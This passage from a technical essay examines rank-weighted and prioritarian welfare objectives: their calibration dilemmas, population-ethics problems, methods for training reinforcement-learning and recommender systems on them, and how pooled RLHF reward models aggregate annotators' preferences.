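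A designer can avoid this by mixing some equal weighting into the importance function. With I(p) = 0.2p + 0.8p², weights in a large population range from 0.2 to 1.8 times the average. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest never exceeds 9, so a gain of 9 points is enough in the example.

### A calibration dilemma for transforms

*Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022) shows that choosing γ or k by judging small cases, where intuitions feel secure, can lead to very bad results in large ones. The argument builds on Matthew Rabin's theorem that someone who maximises expected utility and turns down modest gambles over money must also turn down extremely favourable ones with higher stakes.

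Suppose Ann and Bob both have w points, and a change would take 0.9 points from Ann and give Bob 1. The total would rise by only 0.1 points, so keeping the two equal seems reasonable. Now suppose an absolute objective keeps them equal at every level w, and let D be the value it assigns to Ann's last 0.9 points.

Because the objective rejects the change at w, the first point above w must be worth less than D. Because it also rejects the change at w + 1, the second point must be worth less than the 0.9 points just below w + 1. Those 0.9 points are worth at most nine-tenths of the whole first point, since the transform is concave. The same argument applies at each step, so every further point is worth less than nine-tenths of the one before. All possible gains above w are together worth less than

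D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D

Each successive point below w is worth more than the one before, and losing eight points lowers the objective by more than 13D. The objective therefore rules out taking 8 points from Ann for any gain to Bob, however large, even if both start at 10,000.

A prioritarian might reply that priority should fade among the very well off. But even if the objective requires the small choice only at levels up to 100, Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that it must still rank an outcome with everyone at 75 above one with half the people at 50 and half at 1,771.

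Power transforms depend only on ratios, so a single small choice commits them at every utility level. If such an objective ranks (100, 100) above (99.05, 101), then no gain to one person can outweigh cutting the utility of another who started at the same level by a fifth. This ranking requires a γ of about 5.3 or more, which is very steep, but any γ above 1 produces a similar limit because the transform approaches a ceiling. For example, with v(u) = −1/u, if two people start equal, halving one person's utility outweighs any gain to the other. Keeping γ at 1 or below avoids the ceiling, but the logarithm (γ = 1) keeps Ann and Bob equal in the original case only if they have fewer than 9 points each.

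A utilitarian sum with a concave utility of money has the same problem. Suppose two people have equal wealth and, at every level up to $100,000, a utilitarian would rather leave them equal than give one $1,000 and take $500 from the other. If the only reason is that extra money benefits people less as they get richer, Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that the utilitarian must also prefer $75,000 each to $67,000 for one and $17 trillion for the other.

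### A calibration dilemma for rank weights

Rank weights avoid that dilemma. With two people, the worse-off person's weight only has to be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the other's to reject a trade in which the worse-off person loses 0.9 points and the other gains 1. If it is only slightly more, a gain of just over 9 points for the better-off person can outweigh a loss of 8 for the worse-off person.

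The problem arises in larger populations. Suppose 10,000 people are ordered from worst-off to best-off, and for every two neighbours in the ordering there is at least one situation in which the objective keeps both at the same level rather than lowering one by 0.9 and raising the other by 1, with neither passing anyone else. Then each person's weight must be more than 1.11 times that of the next better-off person. These ratios multiply over 5,000 positions, so the worse-off half's total weight is at least 1/0.9^5000 times the better-off half's. The objective must then reject taking 2 points from each person in the worse-off half, even if doing so would give everyone in the better-off half about 10^229 points.

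| Population | Gain per person in the better-off half that a 2-point loss for the worse-off half outweighs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 388 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^229 |

Restricting the small choice to the poorest 1,000 people, a tenth of the population, doesn't help much. A loss of 2 points for them would still outweigh a gain of 10^43 points for everyone else.

Nebel and Stefánsson call this dilemma "even more forceful" than the one for transforms. Its results are extreme even when the small trade is almost one for one. Rejecting a loss of 0.99 for a gain of 1 still leads to a figure of about 10^22. The starting assumption is also weak, since it requires only one suitable situation for each pair of neighbours.

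Gini weights avoid the extreme result because they don't always rule out a trade in which a worse-off person loses 0.9 and the next better-off person gains 1. The tenth and eleventh best-off people have weights in the ratio 19 to 21, so this trade counts as an improvement between them and between any neighbours further down. It counts as a worsening only among the very best off, where Nebel and Stefánsson find it strange to care most about small inequalities.

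That is odd, but the assumption about neighbours is open to doubt. In a population of 10,000, neighbours in rank are a hundredth of a percentage point apart, and someone who thinks of rank as a fraction of the population has little reason to give one of them 11% more weight. The intuition that Ann and Bob should be kept equal comes from imagining them alone, and for two people the Gini weights are 3 to 1. The drawback of this reply is that unaffected strangers can change what the system should do for Ann and Bob, which is the separability problem again.

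Objectives outside both families can have the same kind of problem. Nebel and Stefánsson consider one that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. Suppose two people are at w + 100, and the objective ranks leaving two others at w above moving them to w − 0.99 and w + 1. It must then rank everyone at w above half at w − 1 and half at w + 1,000,000. Nebel and Stefánsson hope for a theory that avoids all of these results but are pessimistic about finding one, and they think the dilemmas give utilitarianism some indirect support.

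### Copying the whole population

The weights in the second dilemma apply to positions, such as worst-off or second-worst-off, and shrink by a constant factor from each position to the next. The weights from an importance function apply to fractions of the population, so the two kinds behave differently when a population grows without changing its make-up.

The table compares the outcomes (4, 4) and (2, 11). In this example, positional weights start at 1 for the worst-off person and halve at each step up, while the Gini weights for the two people are 3/4 and 1/4. Each score is divided by the total weight, and the population then grows by copying both people in each outcome.

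| Copies of each person | Equal outcome, either kind | Unequal outcome, positional weights | Unequal outcome, Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.01 | 4.25 |

Gini weights rank the unequal outcome higher however many copies of the population there are, but positional weights rank it lower from the second copy onwards. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) shows that as the number of copies grows, a rule with positional weights that shrink in this way comes to agree with a version of leximin. An absolute objective keeps the same ranking because copying multiplies every term by the same number.

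A ranking that never changes when the population is copied has its own drawback. With Gini weights and a million users, the worst-off user has about two-millionths of the total weight, so the system would take 100 points from that user to give everyone else 0.0003 points each. Raising k from 2 to 5 only raises the gain needed to justify this to a little over 0.0005 points each. The economists Fleurbaey and Tungodden call this pattern the tyranny of aggregation. Under its opposite, the tyranny of non-aggregation, a small gain for the worst-off person can justify sacrifices by any number of others. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) shows that rank weights that keep the ranking unchanged under copying must lead to one tyranny or the other, with or without a transform. Absolute objectives lead to the tyranny of aggregation.

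Positional weights avoid both if they shrink fast enough. Suppose each person's weight is 0.9 times that of the next worse-off person. The worst-off person then always has at least a tenth of the total weight, so offsetting a 100-point loss to them takes a gain of more than 11 points for everyone else, however many people there are. But the resulting view, though less extreme than leximin, is still not moderate, because it can discount large losses to almost nothing. If 100 unaffected people rank between the worst-off person and a group at the top, one extra point for the worst-off person outweighs a loss of 4,000 points for each member of that group, whatever its size.

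### When the number of people can change

Whether an objective sums or averages across people makes no difference while the population is fixed, but it matters once an option can add people, and so does the zero point of the welfare scale. Buchak leaves open how her rule should extend to populations of different sizes.

In total prioritarianism, a new person adds v(u) to the score, so adding someone is an improvement only if v(u) is positive. By convention, a utility of zero separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. The exponential transform does not require a zero point when the population is fixed, but it is negative at every utility level. Without an adjustment, every new person would therefore lower the score. The usual adjustment is to choose a critical level c, at which an added life leaves the score unchanged, and subtract v(c) from each person's term.

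With c at zero, the objective implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Priority for the worse off makes this conclusion easier to reach. Suppose the excellent lives have a welfare of 100 and the poor ones 0.01. Under a utilitarian sum, it takes more than 100 trillion poor lives to outrank ten billion excellent ones. Under a square-root transform, it takes just over one trillion, because the transform reduces the ratio between the value of an excellent life and that of a poor one from 10,000 to 100.

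Setting c above zero creates a different problem, because it can rank a population whose lives are all worth living below one in misery. If c is 10 and there is no transform, a thousand people at −100 score −110,000, while 110,001 people at 9 score −110,001. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the very sadistic conclusion. Averaging avoids both results but ranks a single person at 101 above ten billion people at 100. It can also count adding a miserable life as an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable.

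### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

Asheim and Zuber propose a total that discounts by rank. In the notation used here,

W = β[v(u₍₁₎) − v(c)] + β²[v(u₍₂₎) − v(c)] + … + βⁿ[v(u₍ₙ₎) − v(c)]

where β lies between 0 and 1 and u₍₁₎ again belongs to the worst-off person. As β approaches 1, the rule approaches an ordinary total with a critical level, and as β approaches 0, it approaches a form of leximin.

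The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion because the powers of β have a finite sum. With β = 0.99, c = 0 and no transform, the total for people at a level of 1 stays below 99 however many there are, while a hundred people at 100 score about 6,276. The rule also avoids the very sadistic conclusion, since adding good lives below the critical level can lower the score by only a limited amount. Unlike averaging, it does not always prefer a tiny, slightly happier population. For example, two people at 60 score 118, while one person at 100 scores 99.

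That last figure also shows a drawback, because the rule ranks a single person at 100 above any number of people at 1. Adding someone with a good life can also make an outcome worse, even when c is zero, because everyone better off than the newcomer moves to a position with a smaller weight. When the rule compares populations of different sizes, it can't ignore the people who are unaffected. Asheim and Zuber accept that their rule may have to consider the dead and the population policies of the far future.

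For a fixed β, priority also gets stronger as the population grows. With 10,000 people, β has to be about 0.99978 to give the worse-off half three times the weight of the better-off half. Doubling the population raises that ratio to nine. At β = 0.9, the weights shrink at the same rate as in Nebel and Stefánsson's dilemma, so a population of 10,000 gives the figure of 10^229. Even at β = 0.99, the figure is about 10^22. An operator with a growing user base would have to keep adjusting β to hold the ratio steady, which would bring back the dependence on fractions that the rule avoids in order to escape the two tyrannies.

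### Should a service admit worse-off users?

Suppose a service has ten users at 100 points each, and ten more people apply. Each applicant has 30 points now and would have 40 as a user, and admitting them would not affect anyone else.

| Objective | Whom it counts | Score if refused | Score if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Users | 100 | 70 |
| Gini-weighted average | Users | 100 | 55 |
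| Total of square roots | Users | 100 | 163 |
| Rank-discounted total (β = 0.9, c = 0, no transform) | Users | 586 | 439 |
| Gini-weighted average | Users and applicants | 47.5 | 55 |

Both averages over users favour refusing the applicants, even though admission helps ten people and harms nobody. They would also favour expelling existing users who are worse off than the rest. Under the rank-discounted total, the service would refuse anyone who would have less than about 65 points as a user. With fifty existing users at 100, that threshold rises to 99.5, so a large service would admit only people who would do almost as well as its current users.

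The total of square roots correctly favours admission here, but for a poor reason. It would still favour admission if the applicants had 50 points outside the service and 40 inside, because it includes the 40 points and leaves out the 50 they would give up.

These results come from treating people as if they begin to exist when they open an account. The applicants exist whether or not the service admits them, so the objective should include them in both outcomes, as the last row does. The population is then fixed at twenty, and any objective that satisfies strong Pareto favours admission. A designer needs a theory of variable populations only when a decision affects who will ever live, as with the climate policies that motivate Asheim and Zuber's work.

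### Combining rank weights with a transform

Asheim and Zuber's rule applies rank weights to transformed utilities, as Sakamoto's does, so it is a hybrid whenever v is curved. The table applies to rules with a smooth, strictly concave transform and unequal rank weights.

| Problem | Transform alone | Rank weights alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the zero or unit can change the ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
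| Too cautious for a person alone in the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffected people can change the ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict under uncertainty that no measure of well-being removes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No extra weight for low absolute levels | No | Yes | No |
| Jumps between full equality and no transfer | No | Yes | No |

The hybrid inherits four problems in full and removes two. Even the extra weight it gives to people at low levels doesn't help in every case where one might want it to. Consider the three patients in severe pain, at 8, 9 and 10. Under rank weights alone, a point for the best-off patient counts 0.2 times as much as a point for the worst-off. Adding a logarithm lowers this to 0.16, so anyone who found 0.2 hard to accept has more reason to object to the hybrid.

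The designer also has to set two strengths of priority, and they multiply. If one of two people has a quarter of the other's utility, the square root makes a small gain to the worse-off person count twice as much as the same gain to the other. The Gini weights triple that, for a combined factor of six. A survey about those two people alone can't separate the two effects. Researchers would also need to vary other people's utility levels to see how much of the priority depends on rank.

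A hybrid can violate the Pigou-Dalton principle when some utilities are negative. Asheim and Zuber show that it can satisfy the principle even if v bends upwards in places, provided that the slope of v never rises by a factor greater than the smallest ratio between neighbouring weights. A square root mirrored below zero breaks this condition because its slope becomes infinite at zero. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, (−9, 0) scores −2.25, but transferring one unit of utility from the better-off person to the worse-off one gives (−8, −1), which scores about −2.37. Sakamoto, whose framework allows negative utilities, finds that rank-weighted power transforms generally violate the principle.

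Hybrids do best when the population can vary. Asheim and Zuber show that combining positional weights that shrink fast enough with a concave transform that has a ceiling avoids all three of the troubling conclusions about population size. This combination also guarantees that there is a level of misery so bad that adding even one life at that level is never better than adding any number of good lives. But the ceiling means a limited loss to one person can outweigh any gain to another, and the shrinking weights mean a small loss for the worse-off half of a large population can outweigh almost any gain for the rest. A designer who chose this hybrid for how it treats new lives would therefore face both calibration dilemmas in decisions about existing people.

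## How is a system trained on a rank-weighted objective?

Once a developer has chosen the weights, the next step is to train a policy that scores well under them. Most training methods improve a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. Under a rank-weighted objective, that direction depends on how people currently rank from worst off to best off, so the system has to update the ranking as it learns.

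### The training loop

Siddique and colleagues showed in 2020 how to adapt standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The system receives a separate reward for each user instead of one combined reward, and training repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each user's expected return under the current policy. The critic, a second neural network, predicts these returns from the states in which episodes begin.
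2. Sort the estimates and give each user the weight for their position.
3. Calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters would affect each user's return, and add up these effects using the weights.
4. Move the parameters a little in the direction that raises the weighted sum, then return to step 1.

Step 3 treats the weights as constants, so between sorts the system maximises an ordinary weighted sum. The method therefore needs only small changes to existing algorithms such as PPO and A2C, which directly adjust the probabilities of a policy's actions.

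Suppose a system chooses between two actions, and the score gives weight 3/4 to the worse-off user and 1/4 to the other. Action A gives the first user 10 points and the second user 2, while action B gives them 2 and 8. The policy's only parameter is q, the probability of choosing A, so the users expect 2 + 8q and 8 − 6q points. The slope of the score is (3/4)8 − (1/4)6 = 4.5 when the first user is worse off, and (1/4)8 − (3/4)6 = −2.5 when the second user is. The table starts at q = 0.2, and each step changes q by 0.05 times the slope.

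| Step | q | First user expects | Second user expects | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 5.4 | 5.45 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 7.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 6.2 | 4.85 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 7.0 | 4.25 | −2.5 |

The best value of q is 3/7, which gives both users an expected return of about 5.43 points and therefore a score of about 5.43. Always choosing A scores only 4, and always choosing B scores 3.5. The mixture does better because a different user is worse off under each action, so averaging raises the lower return. The gain appears only when the objective is applied to expected returns, since each single episode still scores 4 or 3.5.

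The choice of algorithm therefore matters. Siddique and colleagues also adapted DQN, which predicts the value of each action and takes the best one. Their version predicts a separate return for each user and picks the action whose predicted returns have the highest rank-weighted score. This version learns a fixed choice for each state, so it can't find the mixture in the example. They also point out that it maximises only a lower bound on the intended objective.

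A system that looks only at future returns can also go wrong partway through an episode. In an example from *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the worse-off user's total has a weight of 0.8 and the better-off user's has 0.2. The first user already has 10 points and the second has none. One action would give the second user 10 points, and the other would give each user 5. Counting only future points, the equal split scores 5 and the other action scores 2. Over the whole episode, the equal split scores 7, and giving all 10 points to the second user scores 10. Standard methods such as DQN assume that the rest of the best plan is also the best plan when only future returns count, which is false here.

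To fix this, the same paper adds each user's points so far to the state, and it claims that policies with memory are fairer. But Siddique and colleagues had already proved that, when the objective is the welfare of expected returns, some policy that looks only at the current state and can randomise does as well as any policy with memory. In the example, if the first user always arrives with 10 points, a policy can always give the 10 points to the second user without needing memory. Memory helps when the objective is expected welfare and the points users have already received vary between episodes, or when the policy can't randomise.

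### Ties and smoothing

The policy in the table keeps jumping back and forth across q = 3/7 because the objective has a kink where the two users are tied, as described earlier. Either user could receive the larger weight at that point, so the objective has no unique gradient there.

Shrinking the steps over time would stop the jumping in this small example. Do and Usunier faced a harder version of the problem because they were choosing rankings of films or music for thousands of users at once. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm is an efficient method for such problems. It repeatedly finds the best rankings for the current weights and moves part of the way towards them, but it may never reach the best policy if the objective has kinks.

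They therefore replace the rank-weighted score g with a smoothed version, its Moreau envelope:

g_β(u) = the highest value of g(z) − ‖u − z‖²/(2β) over all lists z

Here ‖u − z‖² is the squared distance between the two lists of utilities, and β sets the amount of smoothing. With two users and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the first user's weight becomes

1/2 + (u₂ − u₁)/(2β)

with a minimum of 1/4 and a maximum of 3/4. Two tied users both get a weight of 1/2, and the weights move gradually to 3/4 and 1/4 as the gap grows to β/2. If β = 5, the policy in the table settles at about q = 0.48 within a few steps. The users then expect 5.8 and 5.1 points, for a rank-weighted score of 5.30, slightly below the best possible 5.43. A smaller β brings the final policy closer to the optimum but requires smaller steps.

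Do and Usunier start with a large β and reduce it during training. With n users, finding the smoothed weights takes one sort and one further pass through the list, so computing time grows only slightly faster than n. The kinks still slow training. After T steps, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, compared with 1/T for a smooth objective. Do and Usunier ran the rank-weighted method for 5,000 iterations on a music dataset and 50,000 on a film dataset, compared with 1,000 and 5,000 for a smooth additive objective.

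In practice, the unsmoothed method got stuck at a worse policy on the music data. On the film data, it reached the best policy, but more slowly than with strong smoothing.

### Ranks in a sample

Developers usually train on small random batches of data because processing everyone at every step takes too much computation. This suits an absolute prioritarian objective, whose score has one term per person. Ann's record alone is enough to calculate how a change affects her term, and the average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the population average. The fairness measures in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* have this additive form. If Ann's utility is an average over uncertain outcomes, developers have to estimate that average before applying the transform, but they still need no information about anyone else.

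Rank weights depend on the whole population, so a person's rank within a batch can be wrong. In a batch that happens to contain only rich users, someone at 300 may get the largest weight. Batch scores also have a systematic error that repeated sampling doesn't remove. With I(p) = p², the population's score is the average of the lower utility in a random pair of people. A batch of n people has n² pairs, but n of them pair a person with themselves. These pairs contribute that person's utility with no penalty for inequality, so the batch score is too high on average by 1/n of the penalty.

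Suppose a large population is split equally between levels of 100, 200 and 300. The true score is about 155.6, which is 44.4 below the mean.

| Batch size | Average batch score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 177.8 |
| 10 | 160 |
| 100 | 156 |

A system that trains on one person at a time therefore maximises the plain average, whatever weights its developer intended. With Gini weights, leaving out the pairs that contain the same person twice removes the error on average, although individual batches remain noisy. The k-th best-off person in the batch then gets a weight of 2(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), so in a batch of two all the weight goes to the worse-off person.

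Another solution is to sort everyone. Do and Usunier sort up to 15,000 users at every iteration. A larger service could store a sample of utilities and use it to estimate the fraction of people with higher utility than each user. It would have to update the sample during training, because each change to the policy changes people's ranks. The reinforcement-learning experiments below don't need to sample users, because they have at most 16 users or objectives.

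### A game against an adversary

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes rank weighting as a game based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. A player called the Dæmon designs a world, and then an opponent called the Angel chooses which inhabitant the Dæmon becomes. The Angel always picks the worst-off person, so the Dæmon's best strategy is maximin, which means making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

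Cousins then weakens the Angel, who must now choose the probabilities that the Dæmon becomes each inhabitant. If the Angel's only option is equal probabilities, the Dæmon maximises the plain average. If the Angel can assign 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to three people in any order, the Angel, as the Dæmon's opponent, gives 5/9 to the worst-off person. The Dæmon's expected utility is then the rank-weighted score, which is the lowest score over all assignments.

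The game also gives a utilitarian a reason to use rank weights. Suppose a service has two types of user, and the developer knows only that each type makes up between a quarter and three-quarters of the total. The lowest average utility consistent with that information gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse-off type and 1/4 to the other. A cautious utilitarian might maximise this figure, as a relative prioritarian with the same weights would. If a count then showed that the types were equally common, the utilitarian would switch to equal weights, but the relative prioritarian would not. Cousins likewise warns that robustness is different from fairness, because economists can derive the Gini family from axioms about fairness that have nothing to do with uncertainty.

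A developer can also train a system by simulating the game between the policy and the adversary. The policy takes small steps to raise the weighted sum, while the adversary adjusts the weights in small steps to lower it. Cousins shows that this kind of method can work efficiently when the problem is concave in the policy and convex in the weights, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The same work also proposes a family of objectives that combines rank weights with power transforms, similar to the hybrids discussed earlier.

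### Experiments with rankings

Do and Usunier tested their method on listening data from about 2,000 users of Last.fm and ratings from 15,000 users of MovieLens. They estimated how much each user would like each item and treated the estimates as correct, so the experiments test the optimisation rather than the accuracy of those estimates.

In one task, the system balanced the total satisfaction of users against inequality in how much exposure items received. Rank weights applied only to the items. On the Last.fm data, the rank-weighted method found better trade-offs than FairRec, which guarantees each item a minimum exposure, and than a method that reduces the standard deviation of exposure. In the other task, the system balanced the satisfaction of the worst-off quarter or half of users against inequality between items. The rank-weighted method again did best, and the more weight it put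 on the worst-off users, the better they did for a given level of inequality between items.

These experiments include a direct comparison with an absolute objective, a sum of power functions or logarithms, which also performed worse. But the comparison favoured the rank-weighted objective. The researchers measured success by the Gini index and the total utility of the worst-off users, which are both rank-weighted criteria, and tuned their own objective to match them exactly. They say they expected it to win for this reason. If they had measured success by the sum of logarithms, a method that maximised that sum would have had the same advantage. The results show that the training method works, but they give no reason to prefer rank weights to a transform.

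### From the first experiments to June 2026

Siddique and colleagues (2020) compared PPO, A2C and DQN, each trained to maximise the plain sum, with rank-weighted versions of the same algorithms. Their tasks were to conserve sea otters and the abalone they eat, to control traffic lights for four roads, and to share a data centre's bandwidth among 16 computers. They also tested random policies in all three tasks, and simple fixed policies for the traffic lights and the data centre.

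In the conservation task, all three rank-weighted versions produced a lower average population density than their standard counterparts, but a higher density for the worse-off species and a higher rank-weighted score. In the traffic task, rank weighting lengthened the average wait but made waits more even across the roads and improved the rank-weighted score. Rank-weighted PPO did best on that score. In the data-centre task, which included only PPO and A2C, rank weighting also raised the rank-weighted scores and reduced variation between computers.

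The weights in these experiments halve with each step up from the worst-off position. With two species, the ratio is a moderate 2 to 1. With 16 computers, the worst-off one counts 32,768 times as much as the best-off one, and the two worst-off have three-quarters of the total weight. Under the Gini weights, they would have less than a quarter. The data-centre experiment is therefore closer to a test of maximin than of moderate priority for the worse off.

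*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, trains one network for many sets of weights. The weights are an input to the network, so an operator can change them after training. The paper tests three versions: one that uses only the current state, one that keeps track of past rewards, and one that also randomises. It tests them on the two-species problem, collecting three kinds of resource, and choosing advertisements for seven products, with five training runs per method.

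The baselines were Envelope, GPI-LS and PCN, which each learn a range of trade-offs between objectives. The new methods had the highest rank-weighted scores in all three tasks, and in the conservation task the version with both memory and randomisation also did best for the worse-off species. Fairness didn't always reduce total reward. In the resource task, the randomising version had a higher rank-weighted score than the other new methods and collected more in total, but with more inequality. PCN and GPI-LS had low inequality there because they collected little of anything.

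None of those baselines aims at fairness, so the comparison mainly shows that a system trained for a goal does better at it than systems trained for something else. Comparing the new design with the rank-weighted algorithms from 2020 would have been more informative. The paper also tests weights not used in training, including (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). If the system sorts the weights, as a rank-weighted objective requires, the first and last are the same objective and the middle one is a plain average, so these three tests cover only one objective that favours the worse off.

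The resource task also shows that the results depend on units. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point and each stone 0.4. Suppose the first policy collects 4 pieces of gold and 15 stones, and the second collects 7 pieces of gold and 9 stones. With a weight of 3/4 on the lower point total and 1/4 on the higher, the first policy scores 4.5 and the second 4.45. If the designer values stones at 0.8 instead, the second policy scores higher, by 7.05 to 6. A rank-weighted objective therefore violates scale invariance, the axiom that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number should not change which policy is best. The geometric mean satisfies this axiom because doubling one person's utility multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. In this example, the geometric mean ranks the second policy higher at either value.

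Whether the violation is a fault depends on what the numbers represent. If they are comparable measures of well-being, doubling one person's numbers misrepresents how well off that person is, and the choice should change. But if they are arbitrary scores for stones and gold, the designer's choice of scale determines what counts as fair.

### Changing a policy after training: August 2026

In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues tried to make an existing policy fairer without retraining it. Their method trains a separate network to predict how much each action will add to the final rank-weighted score, given what each user has received so far. At each decision, the system multiplies each action's original probability by e raised to λ times the prediction, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. When λ is zero, the original policy is unchanged, and larger values give fairness more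 influence.

They compared these "shaped" policies with standard ones and with the rank-weighted algorithms from 2020. The table shows average results for two of the three tasks. In one, an agent collects three types of resource in a maze, and in the other it harvests four crops. The rank-weighted scores for the maze are the sum of the average lowest, middle and highest returns, weighted by 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 respectively.

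| Agent | Maze: total | Maze: worst-off resource | Maze: rank-weighted | Crops: total | Crops: worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard | 290 | 0.03 | 38 | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, shaped | 296 | 0.22 | 53 | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO, rank-weighted | 280 | 57.05 | 74 | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C, standard | 281 | 0.18 | 49 | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C, shaped | 269 | 0.33 | 52 | 695 | 0.02 |
| A2C, rank-weighted | 257 | 2.79 | 54 | 614 | 0.00 |
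| DQN, standard | 286 | 0.31 | 44 | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN, shaped | 287 | 0.25 | 55 | 639 | 0.22 |
| DQN, rank-weighted | 286 | 0.24 | 48 | 619 | 0.05 |

Training PPO on the rank-weighted objective made by far the largest difference. In the maze, it raised the worst-off resource from almost nothing to 57 points and lowered the total by only 3%. With the crops, it raised the worst-off from almost nothing to 52 but lowered the total by 31%. Under Gini weights for four crops, standard PPO has a rank-weighted score of about 44, shaped PPO scores between 60 and 65, and PPO trained on the rank-weighted objective scores between 85 and 92, depending on how the two middle crops share their harvest.

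Shaping improved the rank-weighted score of every standard agent in the maze, but the gains came from the middle of the distribution, and the result for the worst-off resource or crop barely improved. One likely reason is that the added network learns from the original policy's behaviour, with random actions only a tenth of the time. If that policy collects almost nothing but one crop, the network has little data on how to harvest the others. In the conservation task, however, which has only two species, the shaped policies produced a higher population of the worse-off species than any other method.

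In the crop results, the shaped agents' totals were at least 15% higher than those of the standard agents, which were supposed to maximise the total. A gap that large is possible only if the standard agents' training had fallen well short of the maximum. This left room for shaping to improve both the total and its distribution, which fully trained agents would not have left. The results therefore don't establish Siddique and colleagues' conclusion that shaping improves fairness without sacrificing efficiency.

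The rank-weighted results also vary widely between algorithms. When trained on the rank-weighted objective, A2C still got nearly all its reward from one crop, and DQN left the worst-off resource no better off. The researchers tuned the standard agents' settings but took the rank-weighted agents' settings from the 2020 paper, which used neither the maze nor the crop task. Some of these failures may therefore come from poor settings. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain because each method had only five training runs in the crop task and ten in the maze.

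Neither the 2020 paper nor the two 2026 papers trained an agent on an absolute objective. Fan and colleagues' method for maximising the geometric mean would have been a natural choice for the 2026 papers, which both cite it. A fair comparison would set the transform and the rank weights to give similar priority at typical levels of reward, train agents on both objectives with the same algorithm and amount of tuning, and score every agent on both. The maze results suggest that the two families might often agree in tasks like these. Summing the square roots of the average returns also puts rank-weighted PPO first and standard DQN and PPO last, so an absolute prioritarian would have chosen the same agent.

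## Do language models trained on many people's preferences use rank weights?

The agents in those experiments received a separate reward for each user or resource, so the rewards could be sorted. But standard training of language models on human preferences merges everyone's judgements into a single reward before the model learns from it. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no language model trained on or scored with weights that fall gradually from the worst-off person to the best-off. The search was limited, and such work may exist elsewhere. Several methods combine people's rewards by an explicit rule, but most use a transform or one of the two extremes of rank weighting.

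### What pooled training rewards

Developers fit one Bradley-Terry reward model to all the annotators' choices, then train the language model to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Nobody states a welfare objective, but annotators disagree, and by giving each response a single score, developers resolve those disagreements in a particular way.

Halpern and colleagues identify the rule as a voting method called the Borda count. If data are unlimited and every response can have its own score, the fitted rewards rank responses by how often a random annotator prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B gets the highest reward although most annotators rank A first. The ranking also depends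 on which responses are in the set. If the developer adds three near-copies of A, B wins only 52% of its comparisons and A wins 54%, so A ranks above B.

This rule ranks responses without information about how well off anyone is. It also limits how much a large loss can count. If a response is worse for someone by 1 point of reward, the chance that they choose it falls from 50% to 27%, and if it is worse by 10 points, the chance falls to almost zero. A loss ten times as large therefore moves the pooled share only about twice as far. A concave transform instead makes each further point of loss count for more.

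*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes this effect in terms of weights on users. For normally distributed data, pooled training recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, with weights that depend on how unpredictable each user's choices are. In a single comparison, this unpredictability is measured by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the user chooses a given response. It is 0.25 for a user who is indifferent and about 0.02 for one who picks the same response 98% of the time. People with the strongest preferences therefore get the least weight per unit of preference, regardless of how well off they are.

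Real reward models also can't set each response's score independently, because the same parameters score every response. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Any rank-weighted or absolute prioritarian objective would follow that unanimous preference, if the preferences reflect people's utilities.

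### Rules that state an objective

The simplest explicit rule is to estimate each person's or group's reward and maximise the average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits a reward model to each group and instead trains the language model to raise the lowest group's expected reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It cites the egalitarian rule of maximising the minimum utility among individuals, but applies it to groups.

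Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. A reward model predicts how likely each person is to agree with a statement, given that person's own opinion, and a welfare function combines the predictions. The welfare function comes from the isoelastic family, also called power transforms. For simplicity, they treat the scores as comparable between people. Their main results use the plain sum, and an appendix covers the Nash product and maximin.

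They chose this family because any welfare function that satisfies six axioms belongs to it. Intermediate rank weights are not in the family, so they must violate at least one axiom, presumably separability. Engineers who take a welfare function from this tradition will therefore find the absolute family but not the Gini weights.

| Rule | What it combines | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Annotators' choices | Neither |
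| Average reward | Rewards of people or groups | Utilitarian, the limit of both families |
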